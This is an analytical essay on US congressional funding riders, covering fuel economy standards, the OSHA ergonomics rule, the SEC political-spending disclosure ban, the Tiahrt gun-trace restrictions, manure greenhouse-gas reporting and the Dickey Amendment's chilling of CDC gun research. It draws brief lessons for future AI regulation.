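Representative Tom DeLay of Texas, the ban's main sponsor, told the House in 1995 that NHTSA's plans could lead to a sharp increase in fuel economy standards that would be "devastating to the Nation's economy". Carmakers and their allies also argued that higher standards would force companies to build smaller vehicles, which would limit consumers' choices and cause more deaths. Senator Slade Gorton, a Washington Republican who opposed the ban, replied that Ford had made much the same prediction about small cars in 1974 and had been wrong.

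The safety argument was stronger than Gorton acknowledged. All but two members of the National Research Council's committee concluded that the lighter, smaller cars of the late 1970s and early 1980s had probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 additional deaths in 1993, and that fuel economy standards were partly responsible. The two dissenters thought the effect might have been zero. But the committee also found that reducing the weight of only the heaviest vehicles could improve safety overall. Many of these were light trucks, the subject of NHTSA's 1994 plan. The findings justified redesigning the standards, as NHTSA did for trucks in 2006 by tying each vehicle's target to its size, rather than forbidding the agency to work on the problem.

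The ban had support in Congress. In August 2001, two days after the Academy's study came out, the House voted 269 to 160 against a combined standard of 27.5 miles per gallon for cars and trucks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Congress might well have resisted a large increase even without a rider. But the rider also prevented smaller increases and kept the agency from collecting the evidence Congress would have needed to judge them.

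### A weaker ban on an ergonomics rule

Ergonomics is the design of work to fit the worker. Jobs that require repetitive motion, heavy lifting or awkward postures can injure muscles, tendons and nerves. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, began work on an ergonomics rule in 1992. Major industry groups opposed the draft that OSHA circulated in 1994, and the agency circulated a narrower one in 1995.

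Congress then barred OSHA from using its 1995 and 1996 funds to issue a proposed or final ergonomics rule. According to a 1999 House report, the head of OSHA's ergonomics team said staff could keep working if a ban covered only publication, and would stop only if Congress told them "do not work on any ergonomics standards or go to jail".

The bans still set back the ergonomics rule. OSHA withdrew its draft in June 1995, blaming interference by Congress, according to FindLaw's *OSHA and Ergonomics*. The official in charge of the rule resigned around the time the agency announced that it would not issue a rule soon, according to *Past suggests difficulties ahead for ergonomics rule*. House members proposed banning all work on the rule for fiscal year 1997, but the House rejected the proposal, 216 to 205. The 1998 ban explicitly allowed work on the rule and prohibited only its release.

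OSHA published a proposed ergonomics rule in November 1999. In June 2000 both chambers voted to ban the final version. The House wording, quoted in Packaging World's *House may stymie ergonomics rule*, barred OSHA from using funds to "promulgate, issue, implement, administer or enforce" a rule, but did not include "prepare". President Clinton threatened a veto. In late October negotiators agreed to postpone enforcement until 1 June 2001, when a new president would be in office, but that deal collapsed, according to ISHN's *Ergo dispute dashes $144-billion budget deal* (2000).

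Congress went home for the election without passing a spending law for the Labor Department. OSHA had the rule ready by then and issued it on 14 November 2000.

### Whether delay killed the rule

The ergonomics rule took effect on 16 January 2001, four days before President Bush took office, though most employers did not have to act until October. Congress repealed it in March under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress cancel a recent rule by passing a resolution that the president signs. Representative John Boehner of Ohio noted in the debate that this was the first time the House had acted under that law (Congressional Record, 2001). The Act also forbids an agency to reissue a canceled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

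If OSHA had issued the same rule a year earlier, Congress could have passed the same resolution, but Clinton would almost certainly have vetoed it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and in August 1999 the House had voted only 217 to 209 for a bill to delay the rule. By 2001 the period for a quick repeal would have closed. According to Rappaport's *Ergonomics in the Workplace* (2001), the Bush administration could still have revoked the rule, but only by writing a new one with evidence and analysis at least as thorough as OSHA's.

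The riders were only partly responsible for OSHA finishing so late. OSHA had not proposed a rule in the three years before the first ban. It also did not propose one in fiscal year 1997, when it was free to, and it took more than a year to do so after the last ban expired. But the bans covered most of three fiscal years, and the rule would have survived if OSHA had finished a year earlier. The riders probably helped kill the rule, although the election and the Congressional Review Act were also necessary.

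Delay had the opposite result for fuel economy. Congress had kept the Clinton administration from raising the standard, but the Bush administration, which took office after the 2000 election, asked for permission to raise it and got it. Senator John Kerry of Massachusetts complained in 2001 that opponents of higher standards had trusted NHTSA under Republican presidents, turned to Congress under Clinton, and turned back to NHTSA under Bush. A freeze leaves the decision to a later government, which may be friendlier or more hostile to the rule.

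The value of the lost ergonomics rule is also uncertain. OSHA estimated that the rule would cost employers about $5 billion a year and that savings on injury compensation would cover much or all of that. An industry estimate put the cost as high as $90 billion. Reported injuries from repeated strain had already fallen from 332,000 in 1994 to 255,000 in 1998. Unions credited OSHA's enforcement and joint programs with employers, while an industry coalition argued that the fall showed there was no epidemic.

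### What makes a freeze expensive

The two cases suggest that a ban on preparation costs more than a ban on publication. OSHA could issue its rule as soon as the budget talks failed because its staff had kept working. NHTSA had permission to raise the 2004 truck standard but no evidence to base an increase on, so the freeze in effect lasted another year. (NHTSA then finished its rule faster than OSHA had after its last ban, but it had the Academy's study to draw on, and its rule covered one industry and made a modest change.)

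A freeze also does more harm when the regulated products change quickly. Light trucks made up about 40 percent of vehicle production in model year 1995 and just over half of sales in 2001, so the weaker truck standard applied to a growing share of the vehicles people bought. But engines change slowly enough that NHTSA could still use the Academy's 2002 findings when it redesigned the truck standards in 2006. The hazards of lifting and repetitive work change even more slowly, and new reviews published during the ergonomics dispute added to OSHA's evidence. AI models change much faster than either, so evidence gathered before a freeze could be useless by the time it ends.

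Expertise is the hardest of these losses to reverse. Congress restored NHTSA's authority with a single spending law, but the agency took more than seven years to start rebuilding its engineering staff. In the meantime it could rely on EPA, which Congress had not frozen. If a ban covered every agency with the relevant skills, there would be no other agency to rely on.

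## Riders that block disclosure: political spending, gun traces and farm emissions

The fuel economy freeze kept an agency from working out what a rule should require. Congress has used other funding bans to restrict information. These bans have stopped agencies from making companies disclose their political spending, releasing gun trace records, or collecting data on greenhouse gases from farm manure. A later Congress can let an agency release records it already holds, but it cannot recover records that nobody made.

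### Corporate political spending

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on independent political spending by corporations and unions. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion saw little danger of abuse that shareholders could not correct "through the procedures of corporate democracy" (quoted in Public Citizen's *Trump Administration's Efforts to Strip Shareholder Rights*). But shareholders can object only to spending they know about, and a company that gives money to a trade association or nonprofit can often keep its name off the advertising the money buys.

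In 2011 ten academics petitioned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make public companies disclose their political spending to investors. One of them, Robert Jackson, later became an SEC commissioner. The petition has drawn more than 1.2 million comments, according to Thomson Reuters. Most were form letters, so the number is better evidence of public interest than of what investors need to know. *Congress Preempts SEC and Federal Contractor Political Reporting Requirements* reports that the SEC listed the subject among its priorities for 2013, then dropped it without proposing a rule.

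After Republicans won control of both chambers in the 2014 election, the spending law for fiscal year 2016 included a new rider that barred the SEC from using the law's funds to "finalize, issue, or implement" any rule on the disclosure of political contributions, gifts to tax-exempt organizations or trade association dues. Fortune (2015) called the ban a "temporary and limited" blow to supporters of disclosure. The ban was due to expire the following September, and Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, had made clear she would not pursue the rule anyway. But Congress kept renewing the rider.

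The three verbs leave out the early stages of rulemaking. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, argued in an opinion for a coalition of reform groups that the SEC could still plan and propose a rule, because Congress would have added "plan, propose" or something similar to the list if it had wanted to stop that work. Several Democratic lawmakers, including Senators Charles Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, backed this reading in a letter, according to Common Cause. Congress had written a broader ban before, in the fuel economy rider, which covered "prepare" and "propose". In a letter on the 2018 spending bills, People For the American Way and its allies asked congressional leaders to reject any wording that would limit the SEC's ability to "study, develop, propose" a rule.

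The SEC read the clause much more broadly in a lawsuit over a different rule. The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board, which regulates firms that deal in state and local government bonds, had amended its rule against "pay to play", the practice of donating to officials to win their governments' business. When opponents challenged the amendment in court, the SEC argued that the rider prevented it from defending the case, according to State and Federal Communications (2017). The rider does not contain the word "defend". An agency can evidently read a ban to cover activities the ban does not name, especially if it does not want to do the work.

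No SEC chair used the leeway Coates found in the rider, and the SEC has never proposed a rule on political spending. OSHA's staff kept working on the ergonomics rule during a similar ban because their leaders wanted a rule.

Democrats came close to removing the clause when they controlled Congress. The House voted in 2021 for a spending bill without it, and the Senate committee's draft that October also left it out. In March 2022, with a third stopgap about to expire, Thomson Reuters reported that negotiators had kept the ban and given the SEC more money. The clause became section 633 of the 2022 law. Cydney Posner, who writes about securities law, admitted being surprised to find it there, according to *Political Spending* (2022).

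The rider is very probably still in force. The House bill for fiscal year 2026 repeated it as section 634, which Americans for Financial Reform asked Congress to remove in its *Letter on House FY26 FSGG appropriations* (2025). The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2026 Enacted Legislation* lists the SEC's funding under H.R. 7148, which President Trump signed on 3 February 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 7148 Signed into Law* (2026). Republicans controlled both chambers and had little reason to drop a clause that Democratic majorities had failed to remove. The current stopgap continues the 2026 terms until 11 December. Senate appropriators published the last of their twelve draft spending bills for fiscal year 2027 on 16 November, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations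 bills* (2026), but the two chambers still have to agree on final versions.

Many companies have begun to disclose more of their political spending voluntarily, often under pressure from shareholders, so investors get some information despite the rider. The CPA-Zicklin Index scores companies in the S&P 500, a list of large US firms, on how openly they report political spending and how closely their boards supervise it. The average score rose from about 40 out of 100 in 2015 to more than 50 by 2022. But companies choose what to publish and can stop, and those with the most embarrassing donations have the least reason to start. Public Citizen also argues that the Trump administration has made it harder for shareholders to hold companies to account over this spending.

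The ban probably made little difference before 2021, because no SEC chair in those years was likely to write the rule. Between 2021 and early 2025 the SEC had a Democratic majority that favored more disclosure and might well have written it. The rule might not have lasted, though. In March 2024 the commission required companies to report climate risks, but it paused that requirement when opponents sued and stopped defending it a year later under Republican leadership.

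### Gun traces and the Tiahrt Amendment

When police recover a gun, they can ask ATF, the federal firearms bureau, to trace it. ATF follows the serial number from the manufacturer to the wholesaler and then to the retail dealer, whose records name the first buyer. A single trace may give a detective a lead, and thousands of traces together can show which dealers' guns turn up most often and how soon after the sale. In a 2000 report, ATF found that about 1 percent of dealers accounted for 57 percent of the guns it had traced to active dealers in 1998. Busy shops naturally have more traces, so the figure does not prove that those dealers broke the law, but it gave inspectors an idea of where to look.

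Chicago also asked for these records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, while it was suing gun makers and dealers. A federal appeals court ordered ATF to release the data, but reversed itself in 2005 because Congress had by then used spending laws to protect the data from legal process.

In 2003, Representative Todd Tiahrt, a Kansas Republican, added the rider that became known as the Tiahrt Amendment to the Justice Department's spending bill in committee. It limited the release of gun trace data to genuine criminal investigations and ATF licensing proceedings. Cities, states, researchers, people suing the industry and the general public lost access, according to Giffords, a gun control group. The restriction also covers the reports that dealers must file when someone buys several handguns.

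Related clauses limit what the government may keep or collect. The FBI must destroy its records of approved gun buyers within 24 hours, and ATF may not require dealers to submit their inventories to law enforcement. Even if Congress lifted the ban on releasing trace data, the government would have neither set of records to release.

Police disagreed about whether the amendment helped or hurt them. The Fraternal Order of Police, the largest US police union, supported it, as did ATF. But in June 2007 a group of law enforcement officials urged Congress to repeal it, saying it kept crime gun data from police, according to Police Magazine's *Law Enforcement Leaders Urge Congress to Release Crime Gun Data* (2007). A coalition of 210 mayors, led by Michael Bloomberg of New York, also wanted repeal. The two sides were partly talking about different uses of the data. A detective could still have a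 recovered gun traced, but it was much harder for an official to study where a whole region's crime guns came from.

Congress later loosened the rider. The 2008 spending law allowed ATF to release aggregate data on gun trafficking. In December 2009, Congress let ATF share information with state and local police about any gun it had traced, whether or not the gun had been used in a crime. PolitiFact called this change "relatively minor" and noted that the ban on releasing trace data to the public remained. But Congress has also made the restrictions permanent, so they no longer depend on annual renewal.

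Researchers found ways around the ban in at least some places. A Johns Hopkins University team counted the guns that Milwaukee police recovered between 1996 and 2006 from someone other than the legal buyer within a year of sale. The team used ATF trace data for the early years and, according to ScienceBlog, Milwaukee Police Department data for 2003 to 2006, when the restrictions applied. At the one store the study focused on, the number of guns that soon reached criminals roughly tripled after the restrictions began.

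The study suggested that dealers had become less careful once they no longer risked bad publicity. This is plausible, but the study covered one store in one city, and its data cannot separate the effect of the Tiahrt Amendment from that of other changes at the time. Comparing many cities would have been a better test, and access to ATF's national database would have made that much easier. Without it, researchers have to ask one police department at a time, and many departments do not trace every gun. Only 13 states require police to trace crime guns, according to Everytown's *Repeal Restrictions on Gun Trace Data*. Research money was also short, partly because of the Dickey Amendment.

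Tiahrt defended the amendment in 2013 as a protection for privacy, undercover officers and prison guards. He said ATF had feared that releasing the data would harm its efforts against illegal sales. According to NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, a trafficker could search published records for guns he had sold, or for people he had paid to buy handguns for him, and work out who was investigating him and who had informed on him.

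These are good reasons to withhold names and recent cases, but much weaker reasons to withhold ten-year-old records with the names removed. Tiahrt also cited a New York newspaper that had published gun owners' names, according to WYSU (2013), but the newspaper had used local permit records, not ATF traces.

The NRA's other argument is that traced guns are not a representative sample of guns used in crime. NRA-ILA (2013) pointed out that police trace guns for many reasons, and that ATF's request form has codes for traffic offenses and election law violations. A researcher who treated traced guns as representative would get misleading results, and a newspaper that ranked shops by their number of traces could unfairly harm a dealer. But statisticians routinely work with unrepresentative samples, and outsiders can't check for such mistakes in ATF's own analyses unless they can see the data.

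### What section 588 would add

H.R. 8845, the House's 2027 spending bill for Commerce, Justice and science, would tighten the ban. Section 588 would apply to money from any act, in 2027 and every year after, and would override the trace data provisions in earlier spending laws. It would also cover a second ATF database, the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network, which police use to link shootings by comparing marks on spent cartridge cases.

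The most important change is Section 588's definition of "disclose", which includes "summaries, analyses, correlations" and testimony, even when they reveal none of the underlying data. The ban would also cover any report or system "informed by" the two databases. An ATF analyst could violate it by telling a conference that guns from one state were increasingly turning up in another, even without mentioning any specific gun, dealer or buyer.

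The text still allows disclosure to law enforcement agencies, prosecutors, and federal agencies with a national security or intelligence purpose. Foreign police may receive the information only for criminal cases. The text does not include Congress or GAO among the permitted recipients, so ATF lawyers might conclude that officials could not describe unpublished findings to a congressional committee, although a committee would surely object to that reading.

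Section 588 would also make the data inadmissible in civil lawsuits and administrative hearings, except in cases that ATF brings to enforce federal gun law, so a city or crime victim suing a dealer could not use them as evidence. The bill does not make the data inadmissible in criminal trials, so prosecutors could presumably still use a cartridge match. But it also forbids police and prosecutors to "knowingly and publicly disclose" the data, with no exception for evidence given in open court. A judge would probably read the two parts together and allow the testimony, but defense lawyers could challenge it until a court ruled.

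ATF could still publish totals for guns made, imported and exported, as well as annual statistical reports that did not reveal "trace-specific, case-specific, or system-derived investigative data". One-off studies would be at risk. In 2023 ATF published its first broad analysis of crime guns in about twenty years, and the exceptions in section 588 do not clearly allow another. The Milwaukee researchers' solution might also fail, because police departments would be under the same ban on public disclosure, with the same broad definition of disclosure.

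Two nearby sections would make the underlying records harder to use. Section 580 would stop the Justice Department from using the bill's money to "record, digitalize, or maintain any recording of" the sales records that gun dealers hand over when they go out of business. ATF needs those records to trace guns that closed shops sold. Section 590 would bar federal money for access to outside databases that can identify gun owners. Supporters of such clauses want to prevent a national gun registry, which federal law already forbids. But traces would be slower, which would hurt police as well as researchers.

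### Greenhouse gases from manure

The rider on farm emissions prevented records from being created. In the spending law for 2008, Congress ordered the EPA to require greenhouse gas reports from large sources in every sector of the economy. The EPA's final rule, published on 30 October 2009, covered livestock farms whose manure management systems, such as storage lagoons and pits, released the equivalent of at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year.

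On the same day, President Obama signed the EPA's spending law for 2010. One clause barred the agency from using money from that or any other act to implement a rule that required greenhouse gas reports from manure systems. The EPA did not enforce that part of its rule, and Congress kept renewing the clause.

The EPA expected only about a hundred farms to report under the requirement, and dairies with fewer than about 3,200 cows would not have had to. Opponents' larger worry was that reports on each farm's emissions could become the basis for limits on them. The same spending law barred the EPA from requiring one type of air pollution permit for gases from livestock.

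The EPA still estimates total emissions from manure, using animal numbers, climate and the usual storage methods in each state. It puts manure's share at nearly a tenth of US emissions of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. But the agency has no annual emissions records for individual large farms like those it has had for landfills and power plants. Such records would show which farms emit the most and whether a farm's emissions fell after it changed how it stored manure.

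The rule let farms calculate most of their emissions with standard formulas based on herd size, storage method and temperature. The lost reports would therefore have done little to test the formulas, though they would have improved knowledge of where large sources were and how they operated. Because the clause applies only to mandatory reporting, the EPA may still pay scientists to take measurements at farms that volunteer. Those farms may be cleaner than the rest, though, and no other industry in the program could choose not to report.

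An agency can choose not to collect data even without a rider. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for most industries, which would give power plants and factories much the same exemption that Congress gave livestock farms.

### Why missing data makes later rules harder

A federal agency usually has to justify a new rule with evidence, and courts check whether it has. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an SEC rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors, because the SEC had not properly assessed the rule's economic effects. A future SEC that wanted companies to disclose political spending would face the same test and need to show that the information matters to investors, which is hard when much of the spending is secret. The companies that already publish their spending are a poor guide to the rest because they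 do so voluntarily.

Opponents of regulation can then object that nobody has shown a problem, and they may be right that the evidence is lacking, because the rider's ban prevented anyone from gathering it. The EPA would face a similar difficulty if it wanted to limit methane from the largest farms. It could use national estimates to show that manure matters, but would have trouble saying which farms a rule should cover or what it would cost them.

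Trace data raise a different problem. ATF has the evidence and can use it when writing rules, but researchers cannot check its analysis, and members of Congress who doubt the agency have no independent study to consult. A ban on publishing AI test results would put the public in a similar position.

Congress can also write a rider that requires evidence before a rule takes effect. In November 2014 the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed a safety standard for recreational off-highway vehicles, small open vehicles that can roll over on rough ground. Congress barred the commission from adopting it until the National Academy of Sciences had studied, among other things, how many rollovers the standard would prevent. The spending law for 2026 still blocks the standard until the study is complete (Congressional Record, 2026), though the condition itself seems sensible. The 2027 draft from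 the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would continue the ban and apply a similar condition to a 2022 standard on debris that can pierce the vehicles.

The fuel economy dispute went better because Congress itself commissioned the Academy's study and received it the following year. A ban that ends only when a study is finished can last indefinitely if nobody has to pay for the study or deliver it by a fixed date.

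## The Dickey Amendment and why federal gun research stopped

Congress's best-known research rider doesn't mention research, whereas its riders on gun traces and manure named the information they restricted. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control", and for more than twenty years the agency paid for very little research on guns. The clause allowed CDC managers to continue the research, but they stopped, mainly because Congress had also cut the exact sum they spent on it and might cut more.

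### The program and the 1993 study

CDC, the federal public health agency, set up a branch in 1983 to study violence the way it studied disease. Staff would count cases, work out who was at risk, try a remedy and measure whether it helped. Mark Rosenberg, who led the work on guns, modeled it on road safety. In Texas Public Radio's *CDC Now Has Authority To Research Gun Violence* (2018), Rosenberg said science had reduced car crash deaths without a ban on cars, and the aim was to do the same for guns. In 1992 the work moved into a new National Center for Injury Prevention and Control. By the mid-1990s gun research cost about $2.6 million a year, roughly 6 percent of the center's budget. The rest went to subjects such as car crashes, fires, falls and drowning.

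The program's best-known study appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 1993. Arthur Kellermann, an emergency physician, and his colleagues studied whether keeping a gun at home made people more or less likely to be killed there. They identified homicides that took place in the victim's home in the counties that contain Seattle, Cleveland and Memphis. For each victim, they found a neighbor of the same sex, race and age group, then asked about both households. This case-control design compares people who suffered some harm with similar people who did not.

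The final sample had 388 matched pairs, with guns in 45 percent of the victims' homes and 36 percent of the neighbors'. After adjusting for drug use, earlier fights, arrests, renting and living alone, the researchers calculated that the odds of being killed at home were 2.7 times as high in a household with a gun. Nearly all the extra risk came from relatives and intimate acquaintances, and the team found no sign that guns protected people against intruders.

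Critics had several reasonable objections. Some people may buy a gun because they are already in danger. The researchers adjusted for past violence in the home, but a questionnaire can't capture every threat. Some neighbors may have denied owning a gun, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Only about half of the victims died of gunshot wounds, and the study did not establish that the household's own gun had killed them. It also did not count occasions when someone used a gun in self-defense and nobody died. Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz estimated in 1995 that Americans used guns in self-defense more than two million times a year, though their figure came from a telephone survey and other researchers thought it far too high.

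These objections weaken the claim that the guns caused the deaths, but the association remains. A larger study that recorded when and why each household got its gun could have tested the first objection, but after 1996 there was little federal money for one.

### The case against the injury center

The National Rifle Association (NRA) argued that the injury center was campaigning for gun control at public expense, and it had some evidence. NRA-ILA's *No Fooling* (2025) quotes a 1993 CDC injury control plan that listed a ban on making and selling handguns, except in special circumstances, among measures "to be considered." In 1995 the center helped pay for a newsletter that urged readers to picket gun manufacturers. Representative Bob Barr of Georgia told the House that CDC's director, David Satcher, had agreed that this was improper.

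In 1994 the *Washington Post* reported that Rosenberg wanted Americans to see guns the way they had come to see smoking, which he said was now "dirty, deadly—and banned". He was describing cigarettes, but the NRA took the phrase as a plan for guns.

Defenders of the center replied that scientists reviewed research proposals before it funded them, and that GAO, the National Academy of Sciences and the health department's inspector general had all examined the program. Most of the NRA's evidence concerned a plan, a newsletter and an interview, all of which a ban on advocacy would have dealt with. But the NRA and its allies also attacked the research itself, and they first tried to abolish the center, according to Congressional Digest's *Gun Violence Research* (2015).

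### What Congress enacted

Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican and life member of the NRA, first tried to stop the research outright, according to remarks in the House on 11 July 1996 by David Obey, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee (Congressional Record (1996)). Obey had voted against Dickey's proposal in subcommittee because he thought scientists, not politicians, should decide what to study. He and Bob Livingston, the Louisiana Republican who chaired the full committee, sponsored a narrower clause instead. Under it, no money "made available for injury prevention and control" at CDC could be used "to advocate or promote gun control".

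By Obey's account, then, the clause now called the Dickey Amendment was a substitute for what Dickey had wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019) credits Dickey with introducing it, but Obey's account is more reliable because he was describing his own amendment soon after the event.

The committee also wrote in its report that CDC might need to collect data on gun violence and that it expected research on the subject "to be objective", with impartial peer review of grants. These statements indicate that the committee did not mean to end the research.

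Dickey then moved $2.6 million in full committee from the injury center to a program that trains medical staff for rural and poor areas. Representatives Nita Lowey, a New York Democrat, and Michael Castle, a Delaware Republican, tried to reverse this on the House floor. Lowey told the House twice that their amendment would leave the ban on advocacy in place, and Castle did not object to the ban either. Dickey called the injury center's program "federally funded political advocacy". Obey sided with Dickey on the money because he represented a rural district and thought the training program needed it more.

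Connie Morella, a Maryland Republican who supported Lowey, predicted that the cut would not end gun research, because the center would probably take the money from other work, such as preventing violence against women. The House voted down Lowey's amendment. Morella was wrong about the center, which protected its other programs and gave up the one on guns.

The final text became part of Public Law 104-208 (1996), an omnibus spending law that President Clinton signed on 30 September, hours before the new fiscal year. House and Senate negotiators kept the advocacy clause and restored the $2.6 million to the injury center, but in their report they directed the center to spend it on traumatic brain injury. The center's total budget did not fall, but the effect on gun research was the same as a cut, which is how CDC officials have described it.

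The direction to study brain injury appeared only in report language. CDC could have followed it and still moved other injury funds to gun research, but the political risk was obvious.

### Why the research stopped anyway

A researcher can study guns without advocating gun control, but the line between the two is hard to draw. Reporting that fewer children die in homes where guns are locked away is research, and campaigning for a gun storage law is advocacy, but many public health papers fall somewhere in between because they end with a paragraph on what policymakers might consider. Federal employees were already forbidden to lobby for legislation, so a careful lawyer would assume that Congress meant the new clause to cover something more. In its report, the committee added to the doubt by objecting to CDC policies that "discourage responsible private gun ownership". Kellermann's main finding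 might do that even without a recommendation.

Congress also gave researchers no safe harbor, meaning a list of activities that the law expressly protects. A sentence in the clause exempting research and data collection would have removed most of the uncertainty, but the committee put its reassurance in the report, where it had no legal force. The Congressional Research Service points out that CDC could have asked GAO for an advance decision on whether a particular study was allowed. But each ruling would have covered only one study, and asking for one would have shown the appropriators that the agency still wanted to do the work. An official who willfully violates a funding ban can also, at least on paper, go to prison.

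According to CDC, budget cuts mattered more than doubt about the wording. Its officials told GAO in 2017 that the agency had always read the clause as a ban on advocacy, not on data collection or research. They said it had limited its gun research because its budget had lost the amount it spent on the subject in 1997, and because it had learned that more cuts were possible if the research continued. These officials were speaking twenty years later, and blaming the budget was more comfortable than admitting timidity. But their explanation fits the incentives, because a manager who kept the gun program risked the other 94 percent of the center's budget, which paid for work that few in Congress opposed.

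Three years after the 1996 vote, the NRA's lobbying arm was still arguing, in *Defunding CDC's Nat'l Center For Injury Prevention & Control* (1999), that Congress should close the injury center and give its useful work to other agencies. It claimed that the center's politics made "all research emanating from the CDC suspect", an objection that managers could not satisfy by writing more careful papers.

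Members of Congress could also use the clause to make trouble for particular researchers. In The Politic's *The Right to Research*, Rosenberg explained that a member could write to a research center and accuse it of breaking the ban, and that a reply could take months, so even a false accusation was a burden. He understood the message to scientists as "if you do this kind of research, we can really harass you". Rosenberg led the program and is hardly neutral, but the NRA also connects his departure to his role. *Taxpayer-Funded Advocacy* (2021), from the NRA's lobbying arm, attributes his "involuntary exit" from CDC partly to his remarks about guns. Other managers would have seen that speaking about guns could put their jobs at risk.

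CDC itself then began policing gun research. In 2011 a spokesman told the *New York Times* that the agency asked researchers it funded to warn it before publishing anything about firearms, and that it passed the information on to the NRA as a courtesy. The clause did not require this. University scientists with several CDC grants, mostly on other subjects, had good reason to leave guns out of their next proposals.

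The agency may also have kept quiet about results that gun owners would have liked. From 1996 to 1998, CDC asked about defensive gun use in a large telephone survey but did not report the answers. They came to light in 2018, and Kleck calculated from them that Americans defended themselves with guns more than a million times a year. NRA-ILA takes the silence as proof of bias, but CDC might also have stayed silent because it had just learned to avoid the whole subject.

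Lawyers call this kind of retreat a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear punishment, harassment or the loss of funds. Andrew Morral, who directs a gun research program at the RAND Corporation, used the phrase to describe how administrators became unwilling to invest in the field.

Their caution then spread to students. A researcher at Harvard told GAO that he discouraged new students from working only on guns because they would not be able to make a living, and that he had himself taken on better-funded subjects, including obesity. At Johns Hopkins University, Alexander McCourt saw doctoral students avoid gun research for the same reason. Cassandra Crifasi, who entered the field there in about 2010, thought that fewer than ten people were working full time on guns as a public health problem. By then the shortage of researchers was sustaining itself. The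 Justice Department's research agency was never under the clause and kept funding some gun studies, but department officials told GAO that few people had the expertise to do the work.

### Dickey changes his mind

After the 1996 hearings, one of Dickey's staff invited Rosenberg to the office to go over his data. Dickey joined them, and the two men talked about their children. Dickey later arranged a tour of Congress for Rosenberg's son and his classmates, and Rosenberg helped Dickey's daughter find a job in Atlanta. They became close friends and co-wrote opinion articles supporting gun research.

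Dickey eventually regretted what had happened. "It wasn't necessary that all research stop," he told NPR, as Mother Jones' *The Scientist Whose Gun Research Terrified the NRA* reports. He said he had only wanted to stop CDC from collecting data in order to argue for gun control. That account is more generous than Obey's, in which Dickey's first amendment was aimed at the research itself. Dickey had renounced the clause named after him by the time he died in 2017, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2018).

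His change of heart had little effect on Congress, which had meanwhile widened the ban. The spending law for fiscal year 2012 extended it to the whole health department, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Many accounts quote the wider wording, which covers all funds "made available in this title", as if it dated from 1996.

NIH officials, by contrast, told GAO that the clause did not prevent the agency from funding gun research, although they acknowledged that unstable funding had held the field back. The same restriction on advocacy now applied to two agencies in one department, but only CDC largely avoided the subject. NIH had not lost a gun research budget in 1997, and no lobby was trying to close the agency. This supports CDC's own claim that fear of losing money mattered more than the text.

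### Permission without money

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following month President Obama issued a memorandum ordering CDC and the department's other science agencies to "conduct or sponsor research into the causes of gun violence". The White House did not think it needed to change the clause first. The clause banned only advocacy, so CDC could already do this research.

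CDC still did little. A president can tell an agency that an activity is legal but can't protect its next budget from the committee that writes it. Obama asked Congress for $10 million for the agency's gun research, and Congress refused. After the memorandum, NIH funded three studies explicitly about gun injuries, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, and the Justice Department awarded nearly $2 million in 2014. In 2015 Lowey tried again to remove the clause from the spending bill, and the House Appropriations Committee voted her down, 32 to 19 (The Trace (2015)).

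The second clarification came from Congress, after the shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. The spending law that President Trump signed on 23 March kept the wording of the Dickey Amendment unchanged, though people often describe the clarification as a revision. In the accompanying explanatory statement, Congress noted that the health secretary had said CDC had "the authority to conduct research on the causes of gun violence". Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut suggested that the new language had in effect repealed the old restriction, but researchers told PolitiFact that this went too far.

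They were right, at least for the next year and a half. The 2018 law gave CDC no money for gun research, as the Joint Economic Committee's *Gun Violence* points out. That summer Lowey proposed adding $10 million for this research to the agency's 2019 budget, and the House committee rejected the proposal 32 to 20, according to FOAC, a gun owners' group. By then CDC had resumed very little of the work, despite a direct order from one president and a written assurance from Congress.

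Democrats won the House in the 2018 election, which made Lowey chair of the Appropriations Committee. The House asked for $50 million for gun research for fiscal year 2020, and in December 2019 negotiators settled on $25 million, split equally between CDC and NIH. It was the first money dedicated to the subject since the 1990s. Rosenberg called it "a deal of historic proportions", according to KFF Health News. The Dickey Amendment remained in force while researchers began applying for the grants.

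The order of events is the best evidence of how the rider worked. If CDC had simply misunderstood the clause, one of the clarifications should have revived the research. Instead, an appropriation revived it by paying for the work and showing managers that Congress wanted it. The clarifications still helped, since without them Congress might not have funded research that many members believed it had banned.

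Rosenberg came to think the clause should stay. Some members of Congress wanted to support research without appearing to support gun control, and Rosenberg called the amendment "the perfect thing to protect them". If a later Congress adds a budget and a written assurance, a ban on advocacy can make it politically safer to support the research it once discouraged.

### Funding and staff since 2020

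Congress renewed the $25 million in the following years, and the field grew quickly. Morral estimated that about a hundred projects had funding by summer 2022. That November, a new national conference on gun injuries drew more than 600 people. CDC and NIH awarded over $150 million for the research between 2020 and 2022, according to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*. Three years of the dedicated money would total only $75 million, so the larger figure probably includes grants from NIH's general budget.

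Opponents revived the idea of closing the injury center. The House spending bill for fiscal year 2025 would have ended the center's $761 million in funding, and 164 public health organizations signed a letter opposing it, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges. The bill did not become law.

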